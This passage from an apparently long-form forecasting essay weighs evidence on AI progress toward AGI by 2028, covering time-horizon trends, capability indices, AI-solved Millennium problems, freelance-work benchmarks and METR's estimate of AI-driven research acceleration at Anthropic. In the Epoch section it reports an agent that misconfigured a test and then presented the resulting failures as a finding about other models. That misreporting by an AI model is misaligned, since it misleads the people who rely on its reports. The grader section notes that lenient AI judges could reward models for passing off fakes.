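The measures have also begun to diverge. OpenAI has published data on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The data depart from the earlier trend, with predictions improving unusually fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's new capability measure, MCI, show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, from a research note of 5 December,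 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models could then predict text equally well but score differently once they reason at length. If so, faster improvement in pretraining need not lead to faster improvement in what agents can do.

### The horizon at the end of 2028

If the horizon doubles every 105 days, it grows about 124-fold in two years, compared with only about 11-fold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The table applies both rates to Mythos Preview, then redoes the calculation from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 to the end of 2028, using the newer doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% figures assume that the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon.

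| Starting point | Doubling time | Date reached | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 16 hours | 7 months | Spring 2028 | 170 hours, a working month | 34 hours |
| Mythos Preview, 16 hours | 105 days | Spring 2028 | 2,000 hours, a working year | 400 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours | 7 months | End of 2028 | 640 hours, nearly four working months | 130 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours | 3.6 months | End of 2028 | 8,800 hours, over four working years | 1,800 hours |

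The 2028 projection depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. In the rows that start from Astra, changing the doubling time changes the projection 14-fold. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference equal to about nine months of growth at the faster rate.

Even the last row assumes a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect it to shrink, partly because an AI that could do any task a person can do would have an infinite horizon. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. There would be about 14 doublings by the end of 2028 instead of eight, and the horizon would be about 400 working years. If each took 20% less time, the horizon would become infinite in early 2028. A few years of noisy data can't distinguish a constant doubling time from one that shrinks this slowly. The AI Futures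 Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* lists disagreement about this as one of two huge weaknesses of forecasting from the time horizon.

Growth could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising. METR's November figures showed no slowdown yet.

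### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single set of tasks stops being useful when the best models can do nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

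Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the first and 27% on the second. If a newer model has taken only the second and scored 50%, its capability is 160 and it should score about 88% on the first. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones.

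The ECI has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before, according to *METR Time Horizons*. That supports METR's finding of faster growth, but the two measures are not fully independent because both depend heavily on programming. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics that mostly cover programming and mathematics, the fields where companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools, but a change would have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data.

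A capability index has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. Nobody has shown that a rise from 140 to 150 on a capability index is as large an improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. The same is true of time horizons. A straight line on either chart is a good reason to predict next year's score, but it doesn't show that intelligence is growing steadily or exponentially, or how much of it is left to gain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the two models at the top of the ECI in November on Epoch AI's own tasks, and they still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

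### Comparing events with AI 2027

A scenario can also serve as a trend line if it gives enough numbers and dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with the scenario's predictions, and estimated that progress was at 65%, and later 75%, of the predicted pace.

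The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the trajectory the forecasters had meant to use, but only 0.66 times as fast as the one they published, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

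The revised pace matters for the two-year window. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between 28 and 44 months after publication, or from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay events further. With that adjustment, their estimate for the 65% pace became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

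When the forecasters published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean their central estimates were too early by the same proportion. They have also become more confident again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the speed-up that AI now gives to AI research five months ahead of the scenario, relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In their earlier comparison, AI's contribution to software progress had been one of the quantities running behind.

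### Whether the trend leads to AGI

An AI system with a horizon of four working years by the end of 2028 would be an extraordinary tool for software and machine learning, but most jobs don't consist of self-contained projects with a test at the end. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software would be two years behind if horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost four years behind if they double every seven. One field could therefore reach a given horizon by the end of 2028 while another, growing at the same rate, reaches it only later.

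Models also do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Data from real work suggest the difference is large. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google gives even larger gaps when it uses the best models of September 2026. Their reconstructed 80% horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

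Part of that gap comes from Naam's reconstruction from ECI scores. A fifth of GPT-6 Astra's working week is about eight hours, which would make the ratio to OpenAI's figure 40 instead of 133. Real work may also include requests that nobody could fulfil. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in four is impossible, it has no 80% horizon. These corrections narrow the gap considerably, but a factor of 40 would still be more than five doublings.

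Success half the time is also far from dependable, and retrying only partly solves this. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognise success, it would have completed only about two thirds of the tasks.

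The hardest step is deciding what horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut his median requirement for an automated coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6. Starting from eight hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach 2,000 hours (one working year) in early 2029 and 6,000 hours (three working years) that summer. The trend alone therefore puts an automated coder slightly after the window, and that is only an intermediate step towards AGI. A forecast of AGI within the window also depends on growth accelerating or the requirement being lower.

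Supporters of the extrapolation can reply that the trend has continued even though people have doubted it throughout its history. In March 2025, when models could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, METR introduced the measure and predicted that AI would handle software tasks lasting days or weeks in under five years. The horizon reached a working week about 18 months later. The slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons* has not yet come, and Cotra's forecast was too low even though she allowed for some acceleration.

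That is strong evidence against expecting the trend to flatten soon without a specific reason. Even if the doubling time returns to the earlier seven months, by the end of 2028 models should be able to complete checkable software projects that take people several months, with a success rate of about half. But almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. There is not yet a trend to extrapolate for work that depends on judgement, such as deciding which evaluation is worth building.

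## What AI does and fails to do in science and paid work

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics, but the best model failed most of the projects in a test built from real freelance jobs. If today's AI lacks an essential ingredient, that ingredient should be something the failed projects required but the math problems didn't.

### Two Millennium Prize problems

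The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* any outside force, with the density set to 1. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an example of such a breakdown. A smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up until it breaks down, although its energy stays finite.

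It is easy to write down a flow that breaks down and then use the equation to calculate the force that would drive it, but that force usually becomes infinite too, which the problem forbids. The AI system had to find a flow in which the equation's enormous terms cancelled precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two had been solved. The agents used a model that was still in training and more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems, gave them that solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it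 in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

OpenAI says its staff chose the problems, had separate groups try to prove and disprove the statement, and decided where to concentrate effort, but did not supply the mathematics. Mathematicians had already made progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine describes a 2013 simulation by Hou and Luo in which a fluid in a cylinder seemed likely to break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also just solved a version of the problem without viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledges that they solved it first.

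Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed, but made progress on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

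A person contributed more of the mathematics this time. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas from a much simpler setting and found the right analogous setting for the real problem. Claude then worked out how to make the method succeed there, including a surprising choice about the length of the chain of constructions in the proof. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

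The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published a day later, reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it after running several independent checkers. Mathematicians are taking longer to understand it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). A 265-page guide described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove outright.

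Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. That makes it harder to suspect, as a sceptic could before November, that AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. AI has also failed on famous problems. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem and solved one.

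Physics has no equivalent of Lean for testing whether a theory describes the world. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a proposed quantum theory of gravity that an OpenAI physicist developed with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists were still disputing it in late November, whereas the much longer Riemann proof had passed its main checks within days.

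### Diagnosing simulated patients

AI has achieved a strong result in medicine, on a task closer to ordinary professional work. In 2025 Microsoft tested its MAI-DxO system against physicians on simulated versions of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 85% of the cases correctly, and the physicians about 20%.

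The comparison probably overstates MAI-DxO's advantage in practice, because the physicians could not look anything up or consult a colleague. The simulated cases also had known diagnoses to score answers against. The study did not test whether MAI-DxO could examine patients, win their trust and change a treatment that doesn't work, as doctors in a real clinic have to do.

### Choosing the questions

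People posed both of the Millennium problems that AI solved. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks posing problems is the harder part of mathematics. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, written two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result, he notes that machines have already taken over numerical calculation and much of algebra. He argues that if they take over proof as well, people will still have to choose good questions and open new fields.

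A machine can't find good questions by trying them all. Fifty symbols can form 50⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁶, different lines of 80 characters. Even a machine that could settle any statement in a microsecond would almost never reach an interesting one. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while skipping nearly all the bad ones. Ord sees very little evidence either way about whether AI can do this. No good benchmark exists for this skill, so developers lack both training data and a reliable reward.

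He adds that a question can contain most of the information in a result. If a conjecture takes 200 bits to state, saying whether it is true adds only one more bit. But information is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line and its one-bit answer took 167 years to find.

Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem even without being able to ask powerful questions. He accepts that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples like the Navier–Stokes flow. But he thinks this is much less important in fields where results matter more than understanding, including AI research.

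Patel's reply shows that AI can do extraordinary work without this skill, but not that AI has the skill or will soon acquire it. The Riemann proof slightly weakens Ord's case, because he also counts powerful new methods as deep work and Claude helped invent one. Litt goes further than Patel in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), which takes as a premise that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics.

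Ord observes that someone could have explained curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet it took two thousand years for anyone to think of it. How much this gap matters depends on the definition of AGI. Very few people ever open a new field, so only a definition as demanding as Hassabis's would require an AGI to do so.

### Tests built from paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete freelance projects that a client commissioned. The Decoder reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people decide by majority whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs, which helped create the index, reports 94.4% agreement among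 the judges.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to summer 2026. The November figures come from Anthropic's comparison, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

| Model | Date reported | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | Late 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Summer 2026 | 6.3% |
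| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summer 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise came from better software around the models. By summer, agents had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

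The failures are often obvious to a professional. Fable 5 designed an engagement ring with crude, rounded prongs. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the accompanying 3D model was malformed.

Agents were no less likely to succeed on the projects that took people longer. They finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. METR's time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, so it is a poor guide to this kind of work.

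GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more conventional office work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made training data, tested five models on the public tasks and on new ones it had kept private. Fable 5 fell from 78.6% on the public tasks to 65.3% on the private ones, Claude Opus 5 from 85.6% to 62.9%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 85.2% to 57.8%. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. Some of the higher public scores probably came from practice on similar tasks, because harder tasks alone should have lowered all five scores by roughly the same amount.

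Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on its own employees' work. The models met 65% of the requirements on average but failed every task by the standard for staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

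A score of 65% can be further from success than it sounds. If a piece of work has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets all of them only 12% of the time. If the chance is 98%, it meets all of them 67% of the time. The share of acceptable work can therefore rise suddenly after a long period of steady improvement. This has already happened with basic charts, which Epoch AI removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right first time.

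### Guessing and robots

Models also sometimes guess when they lack the relevant fact. A tester can measure this by taking all the questions a model didn't answer correctly and finding the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and on the rest either give a wrong answer or admit ignorance. If the first gives a wrong answer to 60% of the rest, it is wrong on 24% of all questions. If the second does so for only 5% of the rest, it is wrong on 2%. An employer would have to check the first model's work much more carefully. But developers can discourage guessing by rewarding a model for admitting ignorance, so a tendency to guess is poor evidence that AI needs a new algorithm.

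Robotics is harder to judge because the latest result comes from a simulator. Hinchcliffe reports that on RoboDojo Sim, in which a model controls two simulated robot arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic ran both tests. It is impressive that a general language model can do this at all, but real objects slip, bend and break in ways that a simulator may not reproduce.

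### Revenue and employment

Sales figures are a poor measure of how close AI is to AGI. Rapid revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic shows that customers find their products useful, but a company will pay for a tool that makes a programmer twice as fast even if the tool could never do the programmer's whole job. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much customers expect future models to improve.

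Employment figures are also hard to interpret because interest rates, demand and earlier overhiring affect them. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of AI agents using 34.8 million American job postings. It estimates a firm's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moves with weekly use of agents. A firm one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. But share prices partly reflect investors' expectations, and a manager may stop hiring because AI looks promising, before it can do the work.

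Surveys give mixed answers about AI's effect on employment. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises one in which 78% of firms used AI but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over three years. In a survey by S&P Global, the share of respondents reporting fewer staff because of AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting more, though this doesn't measure how many jobs changed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 indicators of economic transformation by AI, and seven showed no sign of it in May.

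AI can also create work for people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Employment could therefore hold steady even if AI took over many tasks. It could also fall because of a recession while AI hardly improved.

### Why the profile is so uneven

A reader doubted that Patel used AI in a real job, and Patel answered with his example of a model that can solve Millennium problems but can't be his video editor. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything. A video editor has to watch hours of footage, use complicated software, judge what is interesting and gradually learn what an audience likes. Models may fail at this because companies train them mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, because the models can't learn on the job, or because people have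 not yet adapted their work to AI.

Training on checkable answers best explains the present pattern of success in mathematics, a strong result in diagnosis and weaker performance on open-ended work at Epoch AI. The Remote Labor Index shows why this training is hard to extend to such work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge accepted 2.9 times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. A company that used such a judge to reward its models might train them to produce more fakes like the bathroom pictures.

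If this explanation is right, models should improve quickly in 2027 at work that companies can test reliably, such as engineering drawings whose dimensions a program can measure. By the end of 2028, they should do nearly all such digital work well but still lag in graphic design and choosing research questions. Better graders might close the remaining gap, but learning without graders could require a new algorithm.

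The Remote Labor Index offers a test of whether a shortage of good graders is the main obstacle to progress. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, a 27-fold increase in the odds that its work is acceptable. If the odds grew at that rate for another year, the success rate would reach about 95%. If the shortage is the main obstacle, progress should slow before then, as the remaining projects become mostly matters of taste. The rise to 41.3% is already some evidence that the obstacle is not severe, since many of these projects have no simple automatic check.

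Being unable to learn on the job explains less of the failure on these tests, because each project is a single commission. The agent that made the bad ring could have done better without spending six months with the jeweller. This weakness would matter more to Patel, who wants an editor to improve from one episode to the next. If it remains in 2027, AI could do most one-off projects well while companies still keep employees whose value comes from experience with particular clients and colleagues. The difference should persist through 2028 unless developers find a way for models to keep learning, or notes and frequent retraining prove good enough. A fair trial would give an AI system and a new human editor the same 50 episodes and the same feedback, then compare their work on the last ten.

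Slow adoption can explain why changes in the economy lag behind what models can already do. According to the World Bank figures in Orrell's summary, 42.7% of American firms and 23.4% of formal Indian firms use AI, and the gap is larger for advanced uses. If slow adoption is causing the lag, AI's effects on employment and productivity would keep growing through 2027 and 2028 without a new algorithm, even if models stopped improving. AGI could also exist at the end of 2028 and still be hard to detect in that year's economic statistics. Slow adoption can't explain failures on the Remote Labor Index or at Epoch AI, because the researchers gave the work directly to the models.

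## Measurements of AI-driven speed-up inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. If this makes research much faster, the two years to the end of 2028 could bring far more progress than the past two did, and researchers might find any missing algorithm sooner. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers and engineers work with AI than without it. A large labour uplift can produce a much smaller increase in the pace of progress, because models also improve when companies buy more chips, and an engineer who writes code ten times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

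### What companies and their staff report

By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. In May it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures. Making code run faster suits AI unusually well, because every attempt can be scored by timing the code.

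Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times the code still implies that AI has more than doubled researchers' total output, although some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose that before AI, a researcher spent half the week coding and the other half choosing experiments and reading the results. If each line of code still needs as much of that other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would then fill the week. An eightfold rise must mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that researchers now do less of it per line. Kwa assumes that the new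 code is as good and as concise as the old. A commenter on his note suggested that a company might instead be testing many more ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before.

Staff surveys report large speed-ups, but the figures are hard to trust. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites surveys in which Anthropic employees' estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a fourfold speed-up across all of its employees' work, which he calls fourfold serial labour acceleration. AI would have to be as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked, to spend on meetings and thinking as well as coding.

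METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's uplift study, published in February, found a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks that result is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a separate survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

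### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

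METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

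The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models.

Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The range is so wide because the index has no natural unit. Suppose the best model's score rises from 140 to 150 in one year and to 169 in the next. The second gain is 1.9 times the first. But if the index overstates the distance between hard tasks, a better scale might put the last model at 161. The second gain would then be only 1.1 times the first, although each model had answered the same questions correctly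 as before.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so an ordinary pace afterwards would have looked like an acceleration.

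The unreleased models make it less likely that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. METR dated each model from the day when most employees could use it, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Mythos can explain the data on public models. The later internal models don't fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

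### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

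The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore mostly measured AI helping people, which is still some way from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) that could replace them.

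Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is also redacted.

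Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a plausible reason, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the report described it, as its shares went on sale two weeks later. METR kept control of its conclusions and openly criticised the redactions, even though it risked losing future access by doing so. METR's estimate therefore deserves more weight than a company's own figure, but much less than a result that others could reproduce.

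Anthropic's earlier public statement was more cautious than its private one. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). It was also less confident of this than before, because models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used one indicator from that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

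The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before going public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has met the threshold, because it compares recent progress with the average over 19 months, not the fastest sustained rate.

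### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate growth in training compute from improvements in methods. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, or 50-fold combined. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of that growth, or 2,500-fold, into one. If training compute still grows only fivefold, efficiency has to grow 500-fold. That would take about 2.7 years at the old rate (10^2.7 ≈ 500), so algorithmic progress must be about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are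 both uncertain.

The second step allows for experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone has a limited effect. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

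She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has progressed faster for several months has used up more of the easy improvements, so it needs even more labour to keep the same pace. Her final estimate is an uplift of about ten, although she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Cotra compares the speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people have to coordinate and can't do one person's work in a tenth of the time. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

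Her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold in October. METR considers these polls very loose evidence.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the labour needed rises much faster than the overall speed-up. With the same growth rates, and before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires 1.5 times the algorithmic progress and 2.3 times the labour, while a speed-up of 3 requires 4.4 times the algorithmic progress and about 19 times the labour. METR would not have been surprised by either speed-up, so the calculation is compatible with almost any labour uplift between 2 and 19.

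Cotra also considers what would happen if the acceleration caused further acceleration, as in the loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. A simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, then gives superintelligence within a year.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%.

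Their August method shows how sensitive such forecasts are to estimates of uplift. They assumed that the uplift to coding, minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo started from an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, and assumed that an automated coder required an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028. If the 12-fold uplift in October's Slack polls applied to coding, the same method would give February 2027.

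In November they tried several other ways of predicting SAR:

| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated various research tasks | Late 2027 |
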